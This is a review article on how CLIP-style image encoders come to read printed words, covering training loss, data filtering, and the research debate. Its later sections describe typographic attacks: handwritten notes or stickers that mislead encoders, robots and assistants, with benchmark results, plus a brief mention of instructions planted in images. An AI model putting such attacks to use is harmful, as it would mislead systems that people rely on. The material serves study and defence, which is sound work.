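# Should Image Encoders Read Text? The Value and the Cost of CLIP's Ability to Recognise Printed Words

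## How an image encoder comes to read printed words

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a vector, a list of numbers that other programs can store, compare or build on. For most of the 2010s, such networks learned from photographs that people had sorted into a fixed set of categories. In 2021 OpenAI announced CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which learned instead from pictures on the internet and the text that accompanied them. CLIP has one encoder for pictures and one for text. Both produce vectors of the same kind, so a photograph of a lighthouse and the words "a lighthouse by the sea" get similar vectors. The name now also covers models that other groups built on the same plan. These encoders process images for image search, some household robots and many vision-language assistants, which are language models that answer questions about pictures.

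CLIP models learned to read text in images, although nobody labelled the writing in their training pictures. Given a picture of the word "bakery", a CLIP model produces a vector near the one for the typed word. This ability helps with scanned documents, street signs and screenshots, but it also means that a handwritten label on an object can change the model's answer about the object. The ability arises from the training procedure, and researchers disagree about whether an encoder should have it.

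### Training on pictures and captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million pairs of pictures and texts from public sources on the internet for *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They searched with 500,000 queries, mostly common words and article titles from Wikipedia, and took up to 20,000 pairs for each. Both encoders started from random weights.

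Training proceeds in batches of N picture–caption pairs, with N = 32,768 in the original CLIP. The image encoder turns each picture into a vector, and the text encoder does the same for each caption. Scaling each vector to length 1 gives its embedding. For picture i and caption j, the program computes the cosine similarity sᵢⱼ, the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The results form a table with N rows and N columns. The N cells on the diagonal hold the similarities of pairs that occurred together, and the other N² − N cells, over a billion in the original CLIP, hold those of mismatched pairs.

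The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ { log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ) + log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ/τ) ) }

The first logarithm compares picture i with every caption in the batch, and the second compares caption i with every picture. Each fraction is a probability, the true pair's share of the total, so the loss falls as the true pair's score rises relative to the mismatches in its row and column. Dividing the cosines by the temperature τ, a small number learned during training, magnifies small differences between them. Radford and colleagues started τ at 0.07 and capped 1/τ at 100 because training became unstable beyond that.

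If pᵢᵢ is the probability the model assigns to the correct caption for picture i, the slope of the formula's first term with respect to sᵢᵢ is −(1 − pᵢᵢ)/τ. The pressure to improve a pair is therefore proportional to the probability still assigned to the wrong captions. That pressure fades once the model can pick out the right caption, whichever feature of the picture it uses.

### Why the loss rewards reading

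Nothing in the formula mentions objects. Suppose that a batch happens to contain twenty photographs of white mugs, each with a different slogan, and that each caption quotes the slogan. An encoder that recognises mugs and nothing else can narrow the choice to twenty captions but no further. It gives the right one a probability of 1/20, for a loss of about 3.0 on that picture. Now let the encoder pick up the letters as well, and let this raise the true caption's cosine by 0.05 above the other nineteen. With 1/τ = 100 the probability becomes e⁵/(e⁵ + 19), or about 0.89, and the loss drops to 0.12. (The numbers are invented, and the sum leaves out captions about other things.)

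Conversely, an encoder that picked up the slogan could do just as well on these twenty pairs without any representation of a mug, if the words distinguished the caption well enough from the others in the batch. Training on these pictures would then teach it little about mugs. Large batches probably strengthen this effect, since they make it more likely that several similar objects appear together and only the writing tells them apart. According to *SuperCLIP* (2025), batches typically contain 16,000 pairs or more because performance drops quickly with small ones.

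An encoder can learn to read this way only if captions repeat the words in their pictures. Web captions often do, as *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (Lin et al., 2023) documents. Reading is a by-product of training on these captions, which happen to supply the words, so no one needs to label where the writing is or what it spells.

The ability to read, a by-product of CLIP's training, appears later than the ability to recognise objects. Park, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models*, trained CLIP models on a web collection of 1.4 billion image-text pairs, saved 32 snapshots during each run, and tested every snapshot on 3,000 captions. Each caption had two pictures, an AI-generated image of the scene it described and an image of its words in varying fonts and colours. Recognition of ordinary objects improved steadily from the start.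 The ability to match a picture of words to the same words as text stayed poor until about 200 million training examples and then rose abruptly, whether the full run was 256 million, 640 million or 1.28 billion examples long. Among 114 publicly available CLIP models, the jump came at roughly 40% accuracy on ImageNet, the standard test of sorting photographs into 1,000 categories.

Park and colleagues take the delay as a sign that contrastive training favours general meaning first and symbols afterwards. The timing is consistent with this but doesn't establish it, because their runs varied the length of training and the size of the model but not the share of pictures that contained text. At about the same point in training, the models began to give a caption a higher score with the picture of its words than with the picture of its scene. The finished models ranked the right caption first for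 over 70% of the word pictures, but found the matching scene for fewer than 10%, or about 20% with a larger network. They therefore place a picture of the word "dog" much closer to the typed word than to a photograph of a dog. This may be because, as Park and colleagues point out, the loss never compares two pictures with each other.

### Classifying pictures, and an apple with a note on it

A trained CLIP model can sort pictures into categories that nobody prepared it for. The user writes a short text for each category, such as "a photo of an apple", and the model picks the text whose embedding lies closest to the picture's. This is zero-shot classification. For a picture x and a list of candidate classes, the probability of class c is

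p(c|x) = exp(s(x,c)/τ) / Σ exp(s(x,c′)/τ)

where the sum runs over all the candidates c′. It is the training task again, with class names in place of captions. Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% on ImageNet this way without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training photographs, a result that a conventional network of a few years earlier had needed all of them to match.

With 1/τ = 100 and again with invented scores, a photograph of an apple might score 0.28 for "apple" and 0.20 for "iPad", the only two candidates. Dividing the gap of 0.08 by τ gives 8, so the probability of "apple" is 1/(1 + e⁻⁸), or about 0.9997. If someone sticks a note reading "iPad" on the apple, the score for "apple" might fall to 0.25 and the score for "iPad" rise to 0.27. "iPad" then leads by 0.02, and its probability is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88.

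The cosine for "apple" has barely moved, and the fruit is still in plain view. The high probability reflects the temperature as much as the evidence, since at this setting a lead of two hundredths is enough for near certainty. The formula also ranks only the labels that the user supplied, and neither accurately describes the picture as an apple with a note on it. Each label gets a single score that has to reflect everything in the picture, including both the fruit and the handwriting. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of misleading labels in household robotics, describes the result as direct competition between visible text and visual evidence.

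The weakness does not depend on the exact form of the loss. SigLIP, a later encoder that robot-control models such as OpenVLA adopted, replaces the comparison across a whole row or column with a separate yes-or-no judgement on each pair. *Not What You Asked For* reports that SigLIP is still vulnerable. This is expected, because its loss also rewards any feature that distinguishes true pairs from false ones.

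### What OpenAI's researchers reported in 2021

Optical character recognition (OCR) means recovering written characters from an image. Early in CLIP's development, Radford and colleagues noticed that it was learning a primitive form of OCR, which seemed to improve steadily over the project. They measured this ability on five image datasets. The scores are percentage accuracies, except for Hateful Memes, which is scored by the area under the ROC curve (50 is chance, 100 is perfect).

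| Test | What the pictures show | Zero-shot CLIP | Simple classifier trained on CLIP's vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 88.4 | 99.2 |
| SVHN | house numbers in street photographs | 51.0 | not reported |
| IIIT5K | single words cropped from photographs | 90.0 | not reported |
| Hateful Memes | pictures with overlaid text | 63.3 | 77.3 |
| SST-2 | film-review sentences rendered as images | 67.9 | 80.5 |

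CLIP's results varied with the kind of text. On handwritten digits, zero-shot CLIP did worse than logistic regression on the raw pixels, a very simple method that scores 92.5%. Radford and colleagues searched the training data and found almost no pictures resembling those digits, whereas digitally rendered text, which CLIP read well, was common. CLIP also captured some of the meaning of the words. On the rendered film reviews, a simple classifier on CLIP's vectors scored about the same as a method that averages ready-made word vectors from typed text (80%), though both were far below the best language models of the time (97.5%). The best of the 56 other vision models tested scored 59%. Radford and colleagues counted OCR among the tasks CLIP had learned to perform, and listed searchable scans, screen readers and licence-plate reading among OCR's uses.

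In March 2021, Goh, Olah and colleagues published *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, which examined CLIP's individual neurons, the units inside a network that each output a single number. They credit Alec Radford with first observing that CLIP was learning to read, and with suggesting attacks through text after it became clear that the model used text to classify pictures. They found a neuron that responded to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the written word "spider". Another responded to piggy banks and to strings of dollar signs, so adding dollar signs to a photograph of a dog could change its classification to "piggy bank".

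*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* also describes units that tracked spelling more than meaning, including one that responded to words according to how closely they resembled "-ing". The model connected some French, German, Spanish and even Indonesian words with their meanings. Goh and colleagues found no case of it doing so for a word in a non-Latin script, although it could tell Arabic, Chinese and Japanese writing apart. OpenAI had filtered the training captions to be English, so here too the model's ability to read is roughly what one would expect from its training text.

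Goh and colleagues then mislabelled everyday objects by hand. The best-known photograph, reproduced in The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*, shows an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note, which the model classified as an iPod. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* introduced the term typographic attack, which now covers any misleading text in a picture or scene that changes a model's answer about what is there. Earlier attacks on image classifiers had usually needed a computed pattern, but OpenAI wrote that this one "requires no more technology than pen and paper."

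Goh and colleagues also used a program to paste words onto ImageNet photographs. With "iPod" written eight times across a meerkat, the model gave iPod a probability of 95.5% and meerkat 0.2%. With "pizza" written eight times across a chihuahua, it gave pizza 83.7%. These examples are weak evidence of how often printed words mislead the model, because eight copies is a lot of text and the model was already unsure about the chihuahua, giving its correct breed only 17.5% in the clean photograph. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2026) have since built a benchmark from photographs of real labels on real objects, with cleaned versions for comparison.

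### One summary vector and many local ones

The encoder computes many vectors for a picture, not only the single embedding discussed so far, and a system's behaviour with text can depend on which of them it uses.

Most CLIP models now in use are Vision Transformers. Such a network cuts the picture into small squares and represents each by a vector of its own, the patch token. The largest model of 2021 took pictures 336 pixels wide and cut them into squares of 14 pixels, which makes 24 × 24 = 576 patch tokens. The network adds one more vector, the class token, which belongs to no particular place. Layer after layer, a mechanism called attention lets each token gather information from the others, and at the end the class token serves as the summary of the whole picture. (CLIP's other early image encoders, of the older ResNet type, have no class token and pool their grid of local features into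 one vector in a last step.)

*CLIP Tricks You* (2026) explains that the contrastive loss acts on the class token, pulling the class token of an image towards the summary token of its caption. Patch tokens are trained only through what they contribute to the class token. Zero-shot classification uses the class token, as does the CLIP score, a similarity measure that people often use to filter training data. Vision-language assistants usually pass the patch tokens to a language model instead, so the model can examine the upper left corner of an invoice separately from the lower right.

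A result about one kind of token therefore need not hold for the other. *Dyslexify*, a defence first described in 2025, switches off certain attention heads, small components in the later layers that carry information about text into the class token. This protects a classifier, but it may not change what an assistant can read, because the letters may still be present in the patch tokens.

### Shortcut or skill

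Critics of CLIP's reading often call it a shortcut. The machine-learning sense of the word comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests, whose examples resemble the training data, but fails when conditions change. In the paper's toy example, a network learns to tell stars from moons using training pictures in which the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons are in the other two corners. The network scores well on new pictures with the same layout but does no better than chance when the shapes move, because it learned their positions, which predicted the training labels as well as shape did.

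For CLIP, the shortcut would be a printed word that lowers the training loss without the model learning to understand the picture, which was the aim of training. The apple fits this description well. Labels on the web mostly match the things they are attached to, so a model that relies on them passes ordinary tests and fails when a label is false. Geirhos and colleagues also warn that larger datasets do not remove shortcut opportunities, and that a network trained to tell examples apart will use any feature that is sufficient to do so.

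Under their definition, a shortcut is also a departure from the intended solution. This part helps the critics less because, they write, which solution is intended is "clearly in the eye of the beholder". Reading the note is a shortcut if the task is to name the fruit, but reading is the intended solution if the task is to find the invoice from March or report what a road sign says. The people who train a general-purpose encoder do not know which of these tasks it will be used for.

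Some researchers would remove an encoder's ability to read printed words, by changing the training data or the finished model, because it lets the model identify an image by its text instead of by what it depicts. Others would keep the ability because assistants, and any system that reads documents or signs, depend on it. A third group would keep it but control how much printed text influences the model, so that the model uses the words only when the question calls for them.

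## The case for removing it from training data

Researchers who want to remove CLIP's ability to read printed words criticise the use of training pairs whose captions quote the words in the picture. An encoder can match a photo of a mug to a caption quoting its slogan just by reading the letters. They argue that this uses training time that could have gone into learning visual features.

Radenovic, Dubey and colleagues (2023), in *Filtering, Distillation, and Hard Negatives for Vision-Language Pre-Training*, reason that when a caption repeats the text in its image, a model can lower its loss just by spotting that text, and that a model trained on such pairs will do worse on tests about objects and scenes. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *T-MARS*, call the pairs wasteful because they reward reading when the aim is to learn visual features. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*,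 Yiqi Lin and colleagues describe a shortcut that lets CLIP reach its training objective "even without perceiving the actual visual concepts". Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Less is More*, add that reading is a different problem from visual understanding and belongs in a separate OCR module. All four groups judge an encoder mainly by zero-shot classification and by retrieval, which means matching captions to pictures in a test collection.

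Whether they are right depends on how common such pairs are, and on whether a model trained without them recognises more.

### How many captions repeat their pictures

Lin and colleagues examined LAION-2B, a public collection of about 1.99 billion web pictures with English captions, which many openly available CLIP models have used for training. They ran a program that finds and transcribes text on every picture. It found text in 1.08 billion of them, or 54.6%. For each pair they then computed

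repeated share = (caption words that also appear in the picture) / (all caption words)

so a four-word caption, two of whose words are on the bottle in the picture, has a repeated share of 0.5. About 664 million pairs had at least one repeated word, which is a third of the collection and 61% of the pictures with text. Averaged over the whole collection, the repeated share was 15.4%. It rose to 30.5% when they also accepted near matches, because the program often misspells what it transcribes.

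These counts are rough. A caption counts as repeating text from its picture even if the only shared word is a common one such as "the", which inflates the 61%, while transcription errors lower it. The paper's introduction also gives a figure of over 90% for captions with a repeated word, which the exact-match counts do not support.

Maini and colleagues checked a much smaller sample by hand. Of 500 LAION pairs, 46.7% had a picture without text and a caption that matched it, and 9.8% had a matching caption but also irrelevant text in the picture, such as a website's name. In 19.1%, both the scene and the printed words matched the caption, as with a wine bottle labelled "vintage" and captioned "vintage wine". In 20.7%, many of them book covers, only the printed words matched. The remaining 3.7% were mismatches. Like the automatic count, the hand count found that captions often repeat the printed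 words, but in nearly half of those pairs a model could also learn from the rest of the picture.

Text is also common in training sets other than LAION. Cao and colleagues, at Apple, found it in about 40% of their 1.1 billion training pictures. Lin and colleagues found it in 37% of CC12M, a smaller collection assembled with hand-written rules. CC12M's captions repeat the text in their pictures much less than LAION's do, though, with an average repeated share of 6.2%. One possible reason is that nobody used CLIP to select them.

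### How CLIP scores favour printed words

LAION's makers collected image-text pairs from the web, computed each pair's CLIP score with OpenAI's model, and discarded those below about 0.28. Fang, Jose and colleagues call this CLIP filtering in *Data Filtering Networks* (2023) and note that most large public collections depend on OpenAI's CLIP in this way.

Lin and colleagues tested how text in a picture affects its score by erasing the text. They filled the text areas with colour from the surrounding pixels and scored the picture again with its original caption. The mean score of pictures with text fell from 0.336 to 0.297. Any damage to a picture might lower its score, so as a control they also erased areas of the same shapes in the wrong places, using the text areas of other pictures. That lowered the mean only to 0.326, so about a quarter of the fall came from the erasing itself. When they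 erased only the words that the caption repeated, the mean fell to 0.299, against 0.334 for the matching control, so the repeated words account for nearly all of the effect. Pictures without any text averaged 0.322.

Suppose that a photograph of a harbour with an accurate but vague caption scores 0.27, while a poster whose caption quotes its slogan scores 0.33 (both scores are invented). A cut-off of 0.28 removes the harbour and keeps the poster. Captions that repeat text in the image therefore make up a larger share of the remaining pairs than they do on the web. A model trained on those pairs learns to respond more strongly to text, and if someone uses it to select the next collection, it gives text-heavy pairs still higher scores. Lin and colleagues regard this feedback loop as a reason to re-examine the whole practice of filtering by score.

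Lin and colleagues offer some evidence of a feedback loop, in which CLIP selects training data for new models that then respond more strongly to text. They rendered single words on blank backgrounds and measured the cosine similarity between each picture and the typed word. OpenAI's CLIP averaged 0.317, while OpenCLIP, an open reproduction trained on LAION-2B, averaged 0.368. But OpenCLIP had about five times as many pairs to learn from and, by the figures that Radenovic and colleagues give, trained on 34 billion examples against 12.8 billion. Cosines from separately trained models are also not strictly comparable. The case for the loop is weakened further by another of Lin and colleagues' results, in which a model trained on 1.28 billion unfiltered web pairs averaged 0.338, more than OpenAI's. Ordinary web captions are evidently enough to teach strong reading, and selection by CLIP score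 can only add to it.

There is better evidence that the CLIP score picks poor training pairs. Lin and colleagues grouped pairs by how much erasing the text lowered their score, then trained a small model on 3 million pairs from each group. Where erasing the text did not lower the score, the pairs had a mean score of 0.319, and the model reached 12.3% on ImageNet. Where erasing it lowered the score by at least 0.3, the mean score was higher, at 0.376, but the model reached only 0.6%, so these pairs were nearly useless for learning to recognise objects.

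When Radenovic and colleagues filtered LAION more strictly, raising the CLIP-score cut-off to 0.35, their model's ImageNet accuracy fell from 60.8% to 52.5%. On raw web data, however, filtering by CLIP score helps a great deal. DataComp is a public benchmark that supplies fixed pools of web pairs and a fixed training recipe, so that only the choice of pairs varies. On its pool of 128 million pairs, Maini and colleagues report ImageNet accuracy of 17.6% without filtering and 27.3% after keeping the 30% of pairs with the highest CLIP scores. The results probably differ because a raw pool contains many mismatched pairs, which the score removes well, whereas most of those have already been removed from LAION.

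Using a filter trained on better data can also break the loop, without any need to look for text. Fang and colleagues found that a CLIP model's accuracy on ImageNet is a poor guide to how well it filters data, and that the quality of the filter's own training data matters much more. They trained a filter on three public collections of cleaner captions, including CC12M, and compared it with OpenAI's CLIP on the same DataComp pool. The model trained on their filter's selection reached 30.7% on ImageNet, compared with 28.5% for the model trained on the selection by OpenAI's CLIP.

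### What models learn from pairs with text

Lin and colleagues then trained CLIP models from scratch on subsets of LAION-2B, keeping all other settings the same. The table gives their results for a Vision Transformer as percentages. Their ResNet models showed the same pattern.

| Training pairs | Number | ImageNet | Retrieval | Average of 38 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures without text | 12 million | 37.0 | 31.8 | 36.4 |
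| Random sample | 12 million | 31.4 | 29.9 | 35.1 |
| Pictures with text only | 12 million | 12.9 | 17.2 | 22.5 |
| Pictures without text | 3 million | 16.2 | 16.4 | 23.4 |
| Random sample | 3 million | 13.1 | 14.8 | 21.0 |
| With text, caption repeats none of it | 3 million | 13.2 | 16.4 | 20.6 |
| With text, caption repeats at least 30% | 3 million | 2.9 | 8.4 | 13.0 |
| With text, every caption word repeated | 3 million | 1.3 | 7.6 | 10.3 |

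The 12-million runs show that pictures with text make poor training material on the whole. In the 3-million runs, most of the damage came from captions that repeated the text in the picture. A model trained entirely on pictures with text, but with captions that repeated none of it, did about as well as one trained on a random sample. When at least 30% of the caption's words also appeared in the picture, ImageNet accuracy fell by more than three quarters.

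The printed text may still reduce accuracy by itself, since training on pictures without text gave 16.2% on ImageNet, against 13.2% for pictures with unrepeated text. The two sets probably also differ in subject, with more products and advertisements among the pictures with text.

Training on pairs whose captions fully repeat the text in the image did not produce the models that read best. Lin and colleagues suspect this is because those captions tend to be short. Models learned to read better from pairs selected by how much erasing the text lowered the CLIP score.

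### What the same pairs do for tasks that need reading

Lin and colleagues' own counter-evidence comes from BLIP, a model that can match pictures with text, caption pictures and answer questions about them. They pre-trained BLIP on several sets of 3 million image-text pairs and then trained it further on each task. Some tasks require reading. TextVQA and ST-VQA ask about words in photographs, and TextCaps requires captions that mention those words. The other tasks use ordinary photographs.

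| Task | Needs reading | Pre-trained without text pictures | Random sample | Text pictures only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA, accuracy | yes | 13.65 | 15.36 | 19.05 |
| ST-VQA, accuracy | yes | 9.29 | 10.48 | 12.65 |
| TextCaps, finding the picture for a caption | yes | 31.83 | 56.34 | 70.10 |
| VQAv2, accuracy | no | 71.22 | 71.07 | 68.94 |
| COCO, finding the picture for a caption | no | 49.96 | 48.91 | 42.89 |

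Training only on pictures that contain text improves reading and harms the rest, as one would expect. The middle column is more relevant to someone building a dataset, because the usual alternative to removing all such pictures is to keep the web's mixture. Removing them raised BLIP's scores by 0.15 points on VQAv2 and about one point on COCO retrieval but lowered its TextCaps retrieval score by more than 24 points, which is a poor trade-off for anyone who needs both abilities.

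CLIP gained much more from the same kind of removal, 5.6 points on ImageNet. BLIP's extra training on each task may have hidden some of the benefit, since that training can make up for weak pre-training. CLIP's zero-shot classification involves no extra training.

Training on more text does not always improve reading. When Lin and colleagues kept only the pairs whose CLIP score fell by at least 0.3 after the text was erased, TextVQA accuracy was 18.44, compared with 21.06 for their best subset, and COCO retrieval dropped to 26.64. They conclude that captions repeating the text in an image help with tasks that involve reading but need careful mixing.

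### Four remedies

The proposals differ in how they decide that a pair is harmful, and therefore in how much useful data they lose.

Cao and colleagues tried the two simplest ways to remove text from training data. They used a text detector to mark every picture containing text, then trained one model with all marked pictures deleted, whatever their captions said, and another with the text in those pictures blurred until it was unreadable. Every model trained for 340,000 steps of about 32,000 image-caption pairs, so pictures in the smaller dataset were repeated more often. To measure the effect of dataset size alone, they also trained a model on 0.7 billion randomly chosen pairs, the same number as remained after deletion.

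Radenovic and colleagues transcribe the text in each picture and drop the picture and its caption if the transcription has a confidence of at least 0.8 and at least five characters match the caption. This keeps pictures with irrelevant text, such as a street scene with a number plate, but drops the "vintage wine" bottle, although the bottle is in plain view. The filter mostly fails on non-English text. It was the last of three steps, after rules that kept only captions that were complex enough and described an action. The action rule had lowered ImageNet accuracy, and the text filter made up that loss and also improved retrieval.

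T-MARS, the method of Maini and colleagues, is an attempt to keep the wine bottle. It works in four steps:

1. A detector finds where the text is, without reading it, which takes about a tenth of the computation of transcription.
2. The program paints each text area with the average colour of the pixels around it.
3. An existing CLIP model scores the painted picture against the original caption.
4. The program discards the half of the pairs with the lowest scores, and training uses the original, unpainted versions of the rest.

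In the invented example above, the poster's score might fall from 0.33 to 0.20 without its slogan, so the filter would remove the pair. The wine bottle's score would fall slightly, and that pair would probably stay. On DataComp, Maini and colleagues used a fixed cut-off of 0.281 instead of halving the dataset.

| Remedy | Pairs before and after | ImageNet accuracy, control and result | Main loss |
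|---|---|---|---|
| Delete all pictures with text (Cao and colleagues) | 1.1 billion to 0.7 billion | 68.2% (random 0.7 billion) to 70.8% | every picture with a sign, label or logo |
| Blur the text (Cao and colleagues) | all 1.1 billion kept | 68.7% (unblurred) to 68.3% | the words, while captions still quote them |
| Drop pairs whose caption overlaps the text (Radenovic and colleagues) | 642 million to 438 million | 58.7% (before this step) to 61.5% | pictures that show the caption's subject as well as naming it |
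| Mask the text and rescore (Maini and colleagues) | 64 million to 32 million | 26.3% (unfiltered) to 32.5% | half the pool, including many pictures without text |

The rows come from different models and pools, so their gains are not comparable. Maini and colleagues, however, ran the overlap rule on their own data, where it reached 29.1% and T-MARS reached 32.5%. On DataComp's 128 million pairs, the figures were 29.4% and 33.0%.

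T-MARS is less selective than described. Of the 500 hand-sorted pairs, it discarded 250, including 95 of the 103 that matched only through text. Those 95, its intended target, made up only 38% of what it removed. It kept 46 of the 96 pairs in which both scene and text matched, more than the 21 kept by the overlap rule but still fewer than half. It also discarded 76 of the 234 pairs that had no text to mask, because CLIP had given them low scores. Some of its gain may therefore come from removing weak captions in general, although CLIP filtering without masking, at the same 50%, did slightly worse than no filtering.

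Deleting all the pictures containing text from the training data also made the model harder to mislead with printed words. Cao and colleagues pasted the name of an easily confused category onto each ImageNet test photograph. This cut the accuracy of the model trained on all 1.1 billion pairs from 68.7% to 35.7%, while the model trained without text pictures fell only from 70.8% to 68.8%. The model trained on pictures with the text blurred scored 45.8% on the altered photographs.

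### Does reading crowd out seeing?

These results show that removing many images of text can improve object recognition, but they don't yet show that learning to read held recognition back. A scanned book cover captioned with its title shows little besides text, so dropping it would free training time for better images whether or not the model had learned to read. The runs on LAION subsets cannot separate these explanations, because the pairs whose captions repeat the most text from the image also have the fewest other things in the image.

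Maini and colleagues came closer with artificial pairs. They began with 180,000 captioned ImageNet photographs and added pairs of one type at a time, keeping the number of training steps fixed. They measured accuracy on ten ImageNet categories and defined each type's utility as the change in accuracy per million pairs added.

| Type of pair added | Utility |
|---|---|
| Photograph with its caption | +0.23 |
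| The same, with an unrelated caption printed on it | +0.24 |
| The same, with its own caption printed on it | +0.27 |
| Unrelated picture with the caption printed on it | −0.89 |
| Unrelated picture, no text | −0.80 |

A photograph with its own caption printed across it was about as useful for training as the plain photograph. If learning to read kept the model from learning to see, the photograph with the printed caption should have been less useful, since the model could match it by the letters alone. This result supports T-MARS over less selective filters, but it undercuts the broader claim that readable captions make a picture less useful for training.

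The experiment may have been too small to test that claim, however. In the runs of Park and colleagues, reading emerged only after about 200 million training examples, so a model trained on a few hundred thousand photographs may never have learned to read. The last two rows are consistent with this. To a model that cannot read, an unrelated picture with the caption printed on it is no different from any other mislabelled picture, and the two kinds of picture did nearly equal harm.

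The blurring result of Cao and colleagues is also ambiguous. Blurring text prevents the model from reading it in training, yet ImageNet accuracy did not rise. Reading may have done no damage, or the benefit of removing it may have been cancelled because blurring also turns every pair that matched only through its text into a mismatched pair.

There is some evidence for the mechanism itself. The model trained on all the data had a lower loss on ordinary batches than on batches without images containing text, so pairs with text were easier to match. Models trained on the data after deletion or blurring had a higher loss on the ordinary batches.

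With the larger ViT-L/14 network, deletion raised ImageNet accuracy by only 0.3 points over training on the full data, from 76.0% to 76.3%, compared with 2.1 points for the smaller network. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that filtering may matter less as models grow. Perhaps a larger network can learn both to read and to recognise objects, in which case the accuracy lost by learning to read is partly due to small model size. Most of the evidence for removal comes from small models. The largest runs by Lin and colleagues used 12 million pairs, compared with 400 million for OpenAI's CLIP.

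Lin and colleagues trained one larger model as a demonstration. They removed every LAION-2B picture with detected text, kept only pairs with a CLIP score above 0.3 and a high rating for visual appeal, and removed duplicates, which left 107 million pairs. The resulting "debiased" model scored 0.163 on matching rendered words with their typed form, about half the 0.317 of OpenAI's CLIP. Its ImageNet accuracy was 52.6%, against 63.3% for OpenAI's model and 66.6% for OpenCLIP.

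That shortfall is not evidence against removing text, because the other two models had roughly four and twenty times as many pairs. The model's lead over one trained on 1.28 billion unfiltered pairs (45.9%) is not evidence for removing text either, because the filters for CLIP score and appearance would have helped with or without the text step. The missing comparison is with a model trained on 107 million pairs that passed the same filters, with text pictures left in.

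Removing these pairs may not remove the ability either. Some web images contain text that no detector finds, and even encoders trained on images without captions learn some features of writing.

### What later data recipes do

The four studies date from 2023, and developers of later encoders do not appear to have followed them when choosing training data. Google's *SigLIP 2* (2025) trains on WebLI, a collection of 10 billion pictures and 12 billion accompanying texts in 109 languages, with 90% of the training mixture from English web pages. The only content filter the paper describes for this data reduces bias concerning sensitive attributes of people, and the paper mentions no rule about text in pictures.

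MetaCLIP, a family of encoders from Meta, selects its pairs differently. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) describes a method that starts from a raw web crawl and balances it across a list of concepts derived from CLIP's original data collection, instead of relying solely on an opaque filter. This reduces the dependence on CLIP scores that feeds the loop. It would not by itself exclude a poster whose caption quotes the slogan, since a slogan can contain a listed concept as easily as a description can.

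General-purpose filters have also overtaken text-specific filters on the latter's own benchmark. The best filter from Fang and colleagues is a small CLIP model that started from OpenAI's weights and was trained on 357 million pairs with human-verified captions, then on COCO, Flickr30k and ImageNet. It scores each picture with any text left in place. A model trained on the pairs it selected from DataComp's pool of 128 million reached 37.1% on ImageNet, compared with 33.0% for T-MARS. Some of that lead probably comes from the filter's training on ImageNet's own training set. Training on descriptive captions may also lower its scores for pairs that match only through text, which would remove some of the same pairs as T-MARS without a text detector.

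Some encoders are meant to read text, and they need the captions that Lin and colleagues would discard. *Handwritten Text Recognition Lives in the High-Pixel Variance Subspace* (2026) includes a SigLIP-style model that learns to read from images of handwritten lines, each paired with its exact transcript.

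## The case for removing it as a security weakness

When Cao and colleagues deleted every picture containing text from their training data, their model also became much harder to mislead with printed words. For security researchers, the main reason to remove the ability to read is the worry that anyone who can put a word in front of a camera can change what a model reports about the scene. How serious this risk is depends on how often such attacks succeed and whether the system needs to read at all.

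### Why a written word is an unusual threat

A typographic attack needs no computed pattern, so the attacker does not need a copy of the model or any test queries. *Not What You Asked For* describes a threat model (the assumptions about what an attacker knows and can do) for a household robot. The attacker might be a visitor with a printed sticker and brief access to the home, who knows only what kinds of things the robot fetches, such as cups or bottles. The visitor never touches the robot's software or sensors, and leaves the sticker behind.

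The same word can mislead many different models because it works through its meaning. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) tested two assistants, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision, with one question about each of 600 pictures containing misleading text. They answered 57.1% correctly, against 88.9% on the same pictures without the misleading text. Changing how the words looked, for example by blurring or rotating them, raised accuracy only to 64.6% on average. Changing or removing their meaning raised it to 86.6%.

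An attacker therefore does not need to know which model processes the camera's images, as long as that model can read text. Wang, Zhao and Larson (2025), in *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*, used CLIP to match misleading words to pictures and found that the words also misled InstructBLIP, an assistant. However, InstructBLIP also uses a CLIP-type image encoder, so the attack transferred between closely related models. Text in a picture can also carry instructions, which an assistant may follow instead of the user's request.

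### What SCAM measured

The largest test with real handwriting is *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2026). Nine contributors used their phones to photograph objects in homes, shops and streets, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated English word written on it. The 1,162 photographs cover 660 object labels and 206 words, including some that matter for driving, such as "pedestrian". *SCAM* also includes two altered copies of each photograph. One covers the writing with the note's own colour, and the other puts the same word back in a computer font. Since the rest of the scene stays the same, comparing the versions isolates the effect of the writing.

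Each encoder had to choose between two labels, the name of the object and the word on the note, such as "clock" and "taxi". Guessing would score 50%, so a score below that means the encoder chose the word on the note more often than the name of the object. Across 99 encoders, mean accuracy was 26 percentage points lower with the handwritten word than with the blank note, and 36 points lower with the computer-printed word. The table gives percentages for a few encoders and assistants. The last number in an encoder's name is the width of its patches in pixels.

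| Model | Kind | Blank note | Handwritten word | Printed word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-L/14 (336-pixel input) | encoder | 99.2 | 33.9 | 26.4 |
| OpenCLIP on LAION-2B, ViT-B/16 | encoder | 98.7 | 69.2 | 52.3 |
| OpenCLIP on LAION-2B, ViT-B/32 | encoder | 98.5 | 74.7 | 56.2 |
| SigLIP, ViT-B/16 | encoder | 99.2 | 81.4 | 75.5 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | assistant | 97.5 | 58.4 | 61.5 |
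| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | assistant | 99.0 | 84.9 | 85.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | assistant | 99.3 | 91.1 | 90.3 |
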